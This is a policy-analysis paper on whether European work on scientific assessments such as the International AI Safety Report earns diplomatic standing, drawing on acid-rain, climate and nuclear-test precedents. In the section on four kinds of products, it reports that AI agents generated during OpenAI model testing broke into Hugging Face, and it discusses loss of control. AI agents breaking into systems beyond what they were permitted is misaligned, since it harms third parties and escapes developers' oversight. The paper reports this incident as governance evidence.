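# Scientific assessment reports as a source of European authority on frontier AI risk

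## Scientific assessments, model tests and the European actors

Much of Europe has little or no ability to test the most advanced AI models, but it can still help write the reports from which other governments learn what those models can do. Few of the leading developers are European, and most of the hardware is outside Europe. In July 2026 a United Nations panel of scientists estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15% (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Yet researchers at European institutes write parts of the main international report on AI risk, and British officials help to run its secretariat.

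It is less clear whether such work earns their governments a place when states negotiate about AI. A government may have epistemic authority, meaning that others believe it on a question because they recognise its expertise. It may still lack diplomatic standing, which is the ability to get invited to the talks, be heard there and affect the outcome.

### Frontier AI and the quarrel over its risks

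Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents built on them. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, from summarising a text to writing software. An agent is a system that uses such a model to act with little human supervision, for instance on a computer. Governments took up the word "frontier" at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Their joint declaration applies the word to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*).

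On that wording, the frontier moves whenever someone builds a better model. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as examples of current language systems. By November, campaigners were writing to EU leaders about the cyberattack capabilities of Mythos, a later model from the American company Anthropic, in an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Few companies can keep up, since a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

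Governments disagree about the risks partly because the evidence is uneven. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic effects such as job losses. They find robust evidence for some harms, including those from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers have little more than modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", and two governments that accept every finding in the report can still resolve it differently.

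Interests also divide them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warned that the geopolitical benefits of AI development may make states reluctant to regulate it. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). The organisers had meant the summit to continue the consensus-building begun at Bletchley, but *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes deep fractures.

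Much of the disagreement is about priorities. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the American speaker focused on adoption and economic growth, while the EU's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. Interested parties had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

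The US government treats frontier AI as a security matter, at least at home. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. The US disagreement with Europe is largely over where to discuss the danger and what to do about it.

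### Four products that look alike

In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was testing two of its models, more than 700 agents generated by those models worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The Portuguese business newspaper ECO reported the case in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The case helps separate four products that readers of AI policy easily confuse, because all four can concern the same model and only one requires anybody to run it.

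OpenAI was carrying out a *model evaluation*, a test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Developers run most of these tests on their own models, but outside experts and government institutes run them too. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. An evaluation yields new evidence about a particular model under particular conditions. In 2025, for example, several developers tested whether their new models could help novices develop biological weapons. They could not rule this out, and released the models with additional safeguards. Such tests require testing capacity: staff, computing power, secure facilities, methods and access to the model.

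OpenAI then gave the authorities a *self-report* about the break-in, meaning information that an organisation provides about itself and that no outsider has checked. The EU's AI Act obliges companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to report safety incidents, and Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to ECO and other journalists that they had done so. She also said that the reports gave Brussels no overall picture, that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that her officials had learned of some cases from the press. Other self-reports are voluntary, such as the "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" that twelve companies published or updated in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve.

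When a developer tests its own model and publishes the result, the test is a model evaluation, but the published account remains a self-report until somebody outside the company has checked it. A government that only reads the account knows what the developer says it found but has not tested the model.

A *scientific assessment* is a report in which experts judge the existing evidence for policymakers, without necessarily producing new evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the main example in this field. An independent writing team led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, produced it, and more than 100 experts contributed in all. The team drew on evidence published before December 2025 and made no specific policy recommendations. Consensus science is what such experts put forward jointly, including their stated disagreements.

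Bengio and colleagues concluded that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas. The break-in at Hugging Face came some months later, so a minister who relied only on their report in August 2026 would have missed the most relevant event of the year. The break-in does not directly contradict their conclusion, because they use "loss of control" only for cases with no clear path to regaining it.

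A *regulatory finding* is a public authority's formal conclusion about a company or product under a law, and it has legal effects. The Commission had sent questions about the AI incidents when Virkkunen spoke in November 2026. She described requests for information as the usual first step, which an investigation could follow. Neither a request nor an open investigation is a finding. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, alter photographs of real people, and the resulting images included at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. In December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still treated the Commission's investigation as a test that the law had yet to pass.

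The European Commission announced in 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Act places extra duties on search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT qualifies because it answers queries partly by searching the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess and reduce the risks that the service poses to minors, elections and public security, among other things.

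Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* points out that the designation implies no wrongdoing. It also required no laboratory testing. The binding decision was based on OpenAI's own disclosures, which put ChatGPT's search function at about 159.1 million users a month, more than three times the threshold. A self-report is adequate for establishing that a product has enough users when the company's own figure is that far above the threshold, but it would be much less adequate for establishing whether a model can break out of its test environment.

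In 2023, Ho and colleagues drew a similar line between judging evidence and checking compliance when they sorted the jobs that international bodies might do for advanced AI. They put "build consensus on opportunities and risks" under science and technology, and "monitor compliance", which covers audits and evaluations, under rulemaking and enforcement. They listed existing consensus-building efforts at the OECD, the G7 and elsewhere, but no existing international institution for monitoring compliance.

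### Who does what

The European Commission is the executive of the European Union, and its AI Office supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

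A legal right to evaluate models does not give a regulator the means to do so. In the open letter that Uuk summarises, the signatories complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and say the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results. The signatories campaign for strict enforcement and have reason to stress the gap. Still, a regulator that learns of incidents from newspapers does not seem to have a full view of them on its own.

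Authorities in the 27 member states share enforcement of parts of the AI Act with the AI Office. One example is the ban on AI tools that produce sexual images of people without their consent, which applies from 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. The member states also meet in an AI Board, and several nominate experts to international assessments separately from the EU.

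The United Kingdom hosted the Bletchley summit and commissioned the International AI Safety Report, according to the sustainable-development think tank IISD. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) tests models and supplies part of the report's secretariat. UK AISI is an AI safety institute, a government body that studies or tests advanced AI. Araujo and colleagues described the British, American and Japanese institutes in 2024 and listed a lack of regulatory powers among the basic features of such institutes. The AI Office does some of the same work, but it is a regulator.

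The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, with mostly wealthy members. It contributed scenarios of AI progress up to 2030 to the International AI Safety Report. It also runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire in which organisations voluntarily describe how they manage AI risk. The questionnaire grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023. The G7 brings together the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings.

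The General Assembly of the United Nations, which has 193 member states, created both the Global Dialogue that met in Geneva and the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. The AI Act has a separate scientific panel, which advises on the EU's own rules.

### Why Europe needs two counts

"Europe" can mean either of two groups of actors. Here, "EU-27" means the EU institutions and member states, and "wider Europe" means these together with the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Ukraine and other European states.

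The European share of nominations to the Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the chair of the International AI Safety Report, depends on whether Europe means the EU-27 or wider Europe. Twenty-nine countries nominated experts to the panel, and the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated one each. Six of the 29 countries are in the EU: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Adding Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom makes nine, and Türkiye, which also belongs to the Council of Europe, would make ten. With the EU's own nominee included, the European share of the 32 nominations is 22% for the EU-27 and 31% for wider Europe without Türkiye.

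The choice between counting only the EU-27 and counting wider Europe matters even more for testing. Of the seven jurisdictions in which Araujo and colleagues found something like an AI safety institute in 2024, the EU-27 accounted for two (the EU itself, with its AI Office, and France, with an evaluation centre). Wider Europe accounted for three, because it includes the United Kingdom, whose institute already employed some of the leading specialists in the field. The claim that Europe cannot test frontier models therefore applies to the EU-27, while crediting Europe with the International AI Safety Report depends heavily on including the United Kingdom. An argument that combines the two claims changes its definition of Europe partway through and oversimplifies the facts.

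International organisations need the same care. An OECD report is not a European product just because the organisation has its headquarters in Paris. The United States and Japan are also members, and OECD staff work for them as much as for France or Germany. In the G7, EU member states hold three of the seven seats, so Europeans have a majority only if the United Kingdom is counted with them.

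## How producing a scientific assessment can give diplomatic standing

A government whose researchers help write a respected report on AI risk may hope that other governments will listen to it more closely in negotiations. For that to happen, those governments must believe its experts, and that belief must influence how they negotiate.

### Being believed and being heeded

A source has epistemic authority only with a particular audience and on a particular question. Foreign ministries, for example, may trust a country's seismologists about underground explosions and ignore its economists. The audience must also believe the source because of what the source knows. A small state that repeats an ally's claims because it needs the ally's protection is not deferring to the ally's knowledge.

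Knowledge can contribute to diplomatic standing, but so can money, weapons, a large market or a veto.

The United States had diplomatic standing but little epistemic authority in the nuclear test talks of the 1980s. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the agreed 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. Many seismologists, including Americans, doubted the estimates behind this accusation, but nobody could negotiate a test ban without the United States.

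Scientists wrote the Global Biodiversity Assessment in the 1990s mainly for the states that had joined the UN biodiversity convention, according to Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*. Those states had little interest in the questions the scientists asked and largely ignored the answers, which they could do without disputing the science.

A government's diplomatic standing has three parts that an outsider can observe. Whether it is *invited* shows in lists of participants and, more tellingly, in who sits in the small groups that draft the text. It is *cited* when other delegations rely on its findings or wording, or when the agreed text includes them. It *changes the outcome* when negotiators reach a different decision from the one they would have reached without it.

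The last part is the hardest to establish because only it requires a guess about what would otherwise have happened. In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) began by judging reports in a similar way, by whether governments adopt policies they would not have adopted otherwise. Researchers can investigate this by comparing officials' beliefs and behaviour in one country over time, or by comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they were not.

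A government can have one part of diplomatic standing without the others. Delegates invite some governments for their market size but never quote their scientists. Citations are also ambiguous, because a minister who quotes an international report may not know or care which countries its authors came from.

### Substitute, complement or prerequisite

A government can invest in assessment work, testing capacity or both. Suppose it wants an international agreement to include a clause on incident reporting. The invented figures below give its chance of getting the clause.

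| How the two relate | Neither | Assessment only | Testing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 10% | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| Complements | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Testing is a prerequisite | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |

Assessment and testing are *substitutes* if each adds less when a government already does the other. In the first row, assessment adds 20 percentage points on its own but only 5 for a government that already tests models. They are *complements* if each adds more when the government also does the other. In the second row, assessment adds 10 points alone and 30 alongside testing. Testing is a *prerequisite* if assessment adds nothing without it, as in the last row.

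Substitutes can be distinguished from complements by adding the chance with both to the chance with neither, then subtracting the chances with each alone. The result is −15 for the substitutes and +20 for the complements. It is also +20 for the prerequisite, which is an extreme kind of complement. These last two can be distinguished by whether the chance in the "assessment only" column is higher than the chance under "neither".

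The relation may differ between the parts of standing. Good assessment work might help a government get invited as much as a laboratory would, but help it much less in changing the outcome. It also matters who has to meet a prerequisite. Every assessment needs evidence that somebody produced, but that does not mean each government behind the assessment must produce its own.

### How experts come to influence states

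Political scientists usually start from the idea of an epistemic community. Haas (1992), introducing a special issue of *International Organization*, defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy enterprise, meaning practices for applying their expertise to a set of problems.

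In Haas's account, experts gain influence when governments face uncertainty. Governments depend on one another's choices and can only partly estimate the consequences of their own, so besides raw data they need an explanation of how a physical or social process works and where a given action would probably lead. Experts who can provide one gain access to officials, who ask for their advice and delegate work to them. If members of the expert network take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view of the problem becomes part of how those institutions routinely work. Officials in one state may then influence those in another, and the resulting cooperation can outlast the distribution of power that first produced it.

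Officials do not always notice how little they understand, so they often turn to experts only when there is a crisis. Haas reports that his contributors drew on two schools of thought about how leaders respond to expert advice. One holds that decision makers defer to whoever can give credible technical advice, and the other that they defer only to advice that helps them do what they already wanted. A government that invests in assessments is assuming that the first view is right, or at least that its rivals are unsure what they want.

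Haas himself concludes that how far states follow expert networks still depends strongly on the international distribution of power. When the evidence is ambiguous and the experts have split into factions, political considerations tend to settle the issue. Earlier studies of scientists' effect on American policy had found, at best, slight and passing influence. Early research on technical cooperation between states found that governments guarded their autonomy there as closely as in security matters, and became less willing to coordinate once they saw the political drawbacks.

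A group that writes a scientific assessment need not be an epistemic community in this sense. The *International AI Safety Report* avoids specific policy recommendations, and its contributors may share standards of evidence, but they hardly have a common policy enterprise. The lack of one may matter less than the definition suggests. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) studies the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control, and finds several factions that shared common ground against intellectual and policy rivals.

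The larger difficulty is that Haas explains how experts influence states but not how a state gains from having the experts. His networks are often transnational, and when they succeed, an idea spreads regardless of which country's experts thought of it. He does treat control over knowledge as a dimension of power, and one can infer some ways a state might benefit: its citizens staff the secretariat, its officials learn the subject early, or its framing of the problem becomes the common one. Adler's case fits the last of these, but the United States also had thousands of warheads, so the case cannot show what the ideas would have achieved alone.

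The later literature is of limited help with such comparisons. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that the concept of epistemic communities had evolved little since 1992 and that most research on it had focused narrowly on groups of scientists.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Cash and colleagues explain why believing the experts is not enough. With one scientist and one decision maker, the scientist has to find out what the decision maker needs to know. If a second scientist gives conflicting advice, the decision maker has to choose whom to believe. If a second decision maker joins, the two may disagree about whether the process treated them fairly. These three problems correspond to salience, credibility and legitimacy.

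*Salience* is the relevance of information to the decisions its users face. Experts achieve it by letting users help set the questions and by answering them on time and at the right level of detail. Farmers, for example, need to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall.

*Credibility* means that the audience considers the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Few ministers can check this themselves, so they judge it "by proxy", as Cash and colleagues put it, based on the process, the people involved and the record of the organisations behind it. Peer review and well-known experts help, as does a history of correct predictions, which takes time to build.

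*Legitimacy* means that the audience considers the process unbiased and fair. It depends on who took part, who chose them, and whether they took other people's values and circumstances into account. Developing countries have often questioned the legitimacy of assessments led by rich countries.

Credibility and legitimacy depend on the audience, so a report that readers in London find credible can seem illegitimate to readers in Nairobi. People are also more inclined to accept information that others already accept, which gives an established assessment an advantage over a new one.

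Making an assessment more relevant, credible or fair can weaken another of these qualities. Involving officials makes the questions more relevant, but can make the answers look political and therefore less credible. Excluding sceptics or unconventional experts may protect credibility, but those excluded will call the process unfair. Widening the membership can fix that, but the new members may redefine the problem until the original audience no longer recognises it.

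Adding scientists from developing countries to an assessment can bring in missing knowledge, make its questions more relevant and widen the sense of ownership at the same time. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and water managers chose the questions for a model of their shrinking aquifer. Federal geologists supplied the modelling and peer review, and local technicians collected measurements from wells. Two intermediaries who answered to both sides coordinated the work. Cash and colleagues contrast this with several districts in Texas, where local managers were ready to regulate pumping but had no such links to researchers and lacked the evidence to convince their constituents.

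Cash and colleagues also argue that each quality has a threshold, so excellent science does not compensate for a process that the audience thinks is rigged. Their later journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concludes that efforts work better when they raise all three qualities at once. Mitchell (2006), in *Global environmental assessments*, reports that the same three qualities are important to how assessments influence environmental policy. The findings agree, but the research teams overlap, so they are not independent confirmations, and the cases are mostly environmental, so they may not apply to a field like AI.

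Legitimacy is especially hard to gain between states. Clark and colleagues describe a long tradition in international relations in which governments assume that others publish information to manipulate them. Governments may therefore see a global assessment as another tool of the powerful. They become more receptive when they recognise that their own welfare depends on what others do in a complex and uncertain situation. Because governments distrust one another's information, one that wants standing from an assessment may persuade others less the more visibly it controls the work.

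### Acid rain: a model built on shared measurements

European governments signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva in 1979, after Scandinavian scientists had linked fish deaths in Scandinavian lakes to sulphur emitted in other countries. An OECD programme had already traced sulphur across borders earlier in the 1970s, and a joint monitoring network called EMEP then took over the task. EMEP combined readings from stations in many countries with weather data, and its centres in Oslo and Moscow calculated how much of each country's sulphur landed in each of the others.

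RAINS, a computer model built at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, estimated each country's emissions from its energy use. It then used EMEP's calculations of how pollution travels through the air to work out how much acid would fall on each part of Europe, and compared this with the amount that local soils and lakes could tolerate. Because it also included the costs of cutting emissions, it could search for the cheapest distribution of cuts that would reach a given environmental target.

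The 1985 sulphur protocol required the same 30% cut from every party, and Britain refused to sign it, although EMEP's figures showed British sulphur falling on Scandinavia. For the 1994 protocol, negotiators used scenarios from the RAINS model as a starting point for bargaining and set different targets for different countries. Several governments accepted smaller cuts than those in the scenarios. The model therefore had a clearer effect on the form of the agreement than on how much governments were willing to pay.

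RAINS was salient because delegates could put their own proposals into it. It had a claim to legitimacy because scientific organisations from both sides of the Cold War had founded IIASA, the institute that built it. Clark and colleagues list IIASA among independent scientific bodies with close ties to policy. The model's credibility rested heavily on measurements that others had made, so its authority came from both synthesis and measurement.

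This is the clearest case of an assessment that depended on measurements without requiring every participant to make them. IIASA needed EMEP, but it did not need its own monitoring stations because governments had agreed to share the data. It is harder to say what Austria gained. Hosting the institute did not give the Austrian delegation the model's influence, and any attempt to use Austria's position as host for that purpose would have damaged the neutrality that made the model acceptable.

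### The climate panel: synthesis with governments in the room

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assesses published research and does not measure the climate itself. It produced six major reports in its first 37 years. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes how the panel selects its authors. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of experts chooses among them by expertise, while also considering geography, gender, institution and discipline. The authors reach agreement through discussion, without votes, and express any remaining uncertainty in fixed terms tied to numerical likelihoods.

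Governments return at the end, when their delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present to defend the underlying evidence. The long chapters are not negotiated this way. Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to claim later that it never accepted the findings, but it also gives every delegation some leverage over what the public will read. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed from one summary several figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The material remained in the full report, which far fewer people open.

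Bommasani sees deep government involvement as a source of the panel's credibility, provided that the scientists remain independent. In Cash and colleagues' terms, this involvement mainly adds legitimacy and salience, and puts some credibility at risk. The Berlin deletions suggest that the risk is real but limited, since governments shortened the summary and left the chapters intact.

Even line-by-line approval does not bind a government to act. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the climate conference in Katowice "welcome" the report. Delegates eventually welcomed its timely completion instead.

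Wealthy countries have supplied a disproportionate share of the panel's authors. Cash and colleagues recount that participants from developing countries questioned early on the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world, and using geography as a criterion for selecting authors helps address that complaint. But authorship is a poor guide to which governments gain influence. American institutions have provided more authors than those of any other country, yet the American government has twice left the Paris Agreement. Scientists take part for their own reasons, and a government can ignore its citizens' expertise.

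A government can apparently gain as much from using an assessment well as from helping to write it. Small island states have few climate laboratories, yet they campaigned successfully for the 1.5°C goal in the Paris Agreement of 2015, and the Paris conference then invited the IPCC to write the special report. These states used the panel's science to support a claim that rested on their exposure to rising seas and their numbers as a coalition.

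The IPCC's authority comes from synthesis, but that synthesis relies on an enormous body of independent measurements. Weather services, satellites and research stations in many countries observe the same atmosphere, so a government that distrusts one record can usually consult another. The IPCC's example shows that the people who write a synthesis need not take the measurements themselves when others do so independently.

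### Listening for nuclear tests

Sweden gave up its plans for nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but it kept a strong interest in stopping other countries' tests. The obstacle was verification, because a state could hide a small underground explosion among the thousands of earthquakes each year, and neither superpower would trust the other's word.

In 1976, on a Swedish initiative, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could work together to detect and identify seismic events. Swedish scientists chaired it. Besides reviewing the literature, the group designed a system for exchanging data and tested it in worldwide exercises in 1984 and 1991, and in a third that began in 1995. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, provides for an international monitoring system that draws heavily on this work.

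Sweden's defence research institute ran a seismic observatory at Hagfors that could record explosions thousands of kilometres away. Swedish experts could therefore check a claim by Washington or Moscow against their own measurements and discuss it as practitioners. The Swedish government's authority came from combining scientific synthesis with independent measurement.

Of the three precedents, this one comes closest to showing that technical work can raise a state's standing, though only in some respects. Sweden had sat in the Geneva disarmament talks since 1962 as one of eight states outside the two military alliances, so it did not owe its invitation to seismology. Its expertise gave it the chair of an influential group and helped shape the verification system, but could not make the nuclear powers negotiate. The experts had met for almost two decades before formal treaty talks began in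 1994, when the nuclear powers were ready, and the treaty has still not entered into force.

One can read the Swedish case as evidence that the observatory and the expert group complemented each other. The observatory made Sweden's work in the group more persuasive, and the group gave the observatory's data a diplomatic use. The history does not show how Sweden would have fared without Hagfors, so it cannot establish that a national observatory was necessary.

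### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A country can measure the sulphur in rain that falls on its own territory, and its seismometers can detect underground nuclear tests abroad, so Sweden needed no permission to record a Soviet test. An unreleased AI model sits on a company's servers and emits no comparable signal. To examine it, an outsider needs the company's consent or a legal power to compel access. In their proposal for an international research project on AI safety, Ho and colleagues named access to models as one of the chief obstacles.

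Private ownership also limits the evidence a synthesis can use. Bommasani notes that even basic information on what people use these models for remains very scarce, despite the many research papers. The acid-rain negotiators had emission figures from governments and could compare them with what EMEP measured. AI assessors have fewer ways to contradict a developer's account of its own model.

The obstacle is smaller for some systems. Outsiders can query a publicly available model through its ordinary interface, and can run a model themselves if its developer has released the weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour. Incidents can also leave traces, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. But an incident is an unplanned and incomplete measurement, whereas the seismic network was already running before the explosion.

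AI models also change faster than the phenomena that climate scientists and seismologists assess. A major IPCC report takes years, but the physics of the atmosphere does not change in that time. The seismologists in Geneva could spend two decades improving their methods because an explosion in 1995 obeyed the same laws as one in 1976. A finding about an AI model, however, may stop being useful when its developer releases a successor. Salience and credibility therefore conflict in AI assessments, because careful review takes time and the delay makes the conclusions less relevant to the models that officials currently face. Past accuracy is also a weaker guide to future accuracy if each new generation of models behaves differently.

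The underlying science is also less developed. Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that an IPCC-like commission for AI would have little research to work with. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is still no consensus on what counts as the state of the art. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can often specify in advance how a system might fail. They break a possible disaster into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. General-purpose AI operates in settings too open-ended for anyone to list every way it might fail. Delegates therefore have no trusted model like RAINS that could estimate how much a proposed safeguard would reduce the risk to each country.

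Nuclear weapons were far more secret than most software, but verification worked because inspectors could learn what they needed without learning how to build a bomb. With AI, the test result may itself be sensitive. A detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack could assist attackers, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold results. Clark and colleagues define assessments as efforts to make knowledge *publicly* available, as distinct from advice prepared for decision makers in private. If the most important test results circulate only in private, a public assessment cannot include them. A government with its own testers can still act on those results or share them selectively with allies, while a government that has only the public report may not know they exist.

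## How the International AI Safety Report is made and what Europeans contribute

The *International AI Safety Report* is the main public assessment of frontier AI. Institutes in wider Europe employ about half of its writers, a British government body runs most of its secretariat, and the EU and nine European states nominate members of its advisory panel. Its Canadian chair has final say over the text.

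### From Bletchley to the second edition

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025). The British government, which hosted the summit, commissioned the report. It chose Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award and sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, as chair, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Britain also supplied the staff, although the mandate came from about 30 governments.

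Bengio's team had about six months to write an interim version, which came out in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. In his closing note to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) credited 75 experts and admitted that, because of the rush, the report left out many important issues or covered them only briefly. He kept companies out of the process to avoid conflicts of interest. The secretariat thanked five organisations for their comments, all of them in the United Kingdom, including the AI Safety Institute, which hosted the secretariat.

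The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit and slightly later than planned. Bengio had invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for it. The UK government (2025) announced that it had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they found "a suitable long-term international home", and that Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025.

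A year between editions soon proved too long. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first of two shorter "Key Updates", explained that AI can change significantly within months, sometimes weeks. That update came out in October 2025 and covered new capabilities. New training techniques had enabled models to reason step by step and work alone for longer, with consequences for biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. The second update, in November, covered safeguards. Bengio (2025) saw tangible progress in training safer models and monitoring their outputs, but wrote that it was often uncertain how well these measures prevented harm.

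The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before a summit in India. It is 220 pages long and covers a narrower subject than the 2025 edition, which also dealt with bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped those topics to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They wanted the report to complement the new UN scientific panel, which has a broader remit and which Bengio also co-chairs.

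The American think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024) had proposed a similar division. The UN would produce broad reports every few years with deep involvement from its member states, and a separate international body would assess the risks from advanced AI every year. Carnegie feared that a purely scientific UN process might dilute the content on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from including every state. The two reports now divide the subject roughly along these lines, but the separate international body does not exist. UK AISI still runs the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal AI research institute that Bengio founded.

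The second edition was still current in September 2026, when The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* described its presentation at Daystar University in Kenya. No later Key Update seems to have come out, and neither Bengio's office nor the British government appears to have announced a 2027 edition. The original plan covered only the first report, with the secretariat to explore options for more, so a third edition probably depends on whether Britain and its partners decide to continue.

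### Who decides what goes into the report

The British government published the rules in February 2024, and its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out who controls each step. The rules formally apply only to the two versions of the first report and call for a review before any further ones. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same arrangement in the second edition.

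When the UK government announced the rules, it said they drew on best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. Unlike an IPCC summary, the AI report does not need governments' approval, and the panel members whom governments nominate can only comment on it.

Each stage of the work gives somebody a different kind of influence:

| Lever | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | The British government, on a mandate from the Bletchley summit |
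| Setting the questions | The chair, with advice from the panel |
| Choosing the authors | The chair, with advice from the secretariat |
| Drafting | The writing team, with the chair deciding the final wording |
| Commenting | The panel, senior advisers, outside experts, companies and civil society groups |
| Running the secretariat | UK AISI and Mila |

Governments limited the questions before Bengio began. His blog post, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, says that the interim report makes no policy recommendations "as requested". Within that limit, he decides the scope. In 2024 he thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope", but in the second edition the panel "provided technical feedback only". If both descriptions are exact, governments had more say over the questions in 2024 than in 2026. This is uncertain because Bengio also writes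 that he narrowed the scope in 2026 after extensive consultation, and he does not name everyone he consulted.

The chair appoints the writers and senior advisers, and no government can veto these appointments. The secretariat handles recruitment and advises on the group's composition. Governments choose only their own nominees to the panel, whose job includes promoting the findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, which lists the members.

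Bengio and colleagues write that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, but the 2024 rules give Bengio, as chair, the final decision on the content, down to the wording. The two statements may rarely conflict in practice, and both exclude governments from the decision.

This gives one person, Bengio, an unusual amount of responsibility. When the second edition came out, he told the news site Transformer, speaking as a researcher and not as chair, that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*). He also leads LawZero, according to the UN's *Panel Members*. A sceptical government could use his advocacy to question the report's neutrality. The large number of reviewers and the rule that the report should describe disagreements objectively partly address that concern.

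Drafts pass through two rounds of review. Specialists first read early drafts of the parts they know about. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then comment on a consolidated draft, and the writers adopt their suggestions "where appropriate". Companies had no role in the interim report, but 18 reviewed the second edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies can therefore comment on findings about their own products, and they also supply much of the evidence for those findings.

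The secretariat's influence is the least visible. Its staff bring the panel together, collate its comments and coordinate the resulting edits. They also advise Bengio on how to make the report suitable for policymakers. Whoever summarises a few dozen sets of comments can affect which ones the writers take seriously, even without meaning to. There is no public evidence that British officials have used this position to promote their government's views, and Bengio wrote in 2024 that the government had agreed to the writers' "complete independence". Still, Britain learns early what other governments object to, which is useful in diplomacy whether or not it affects the text.

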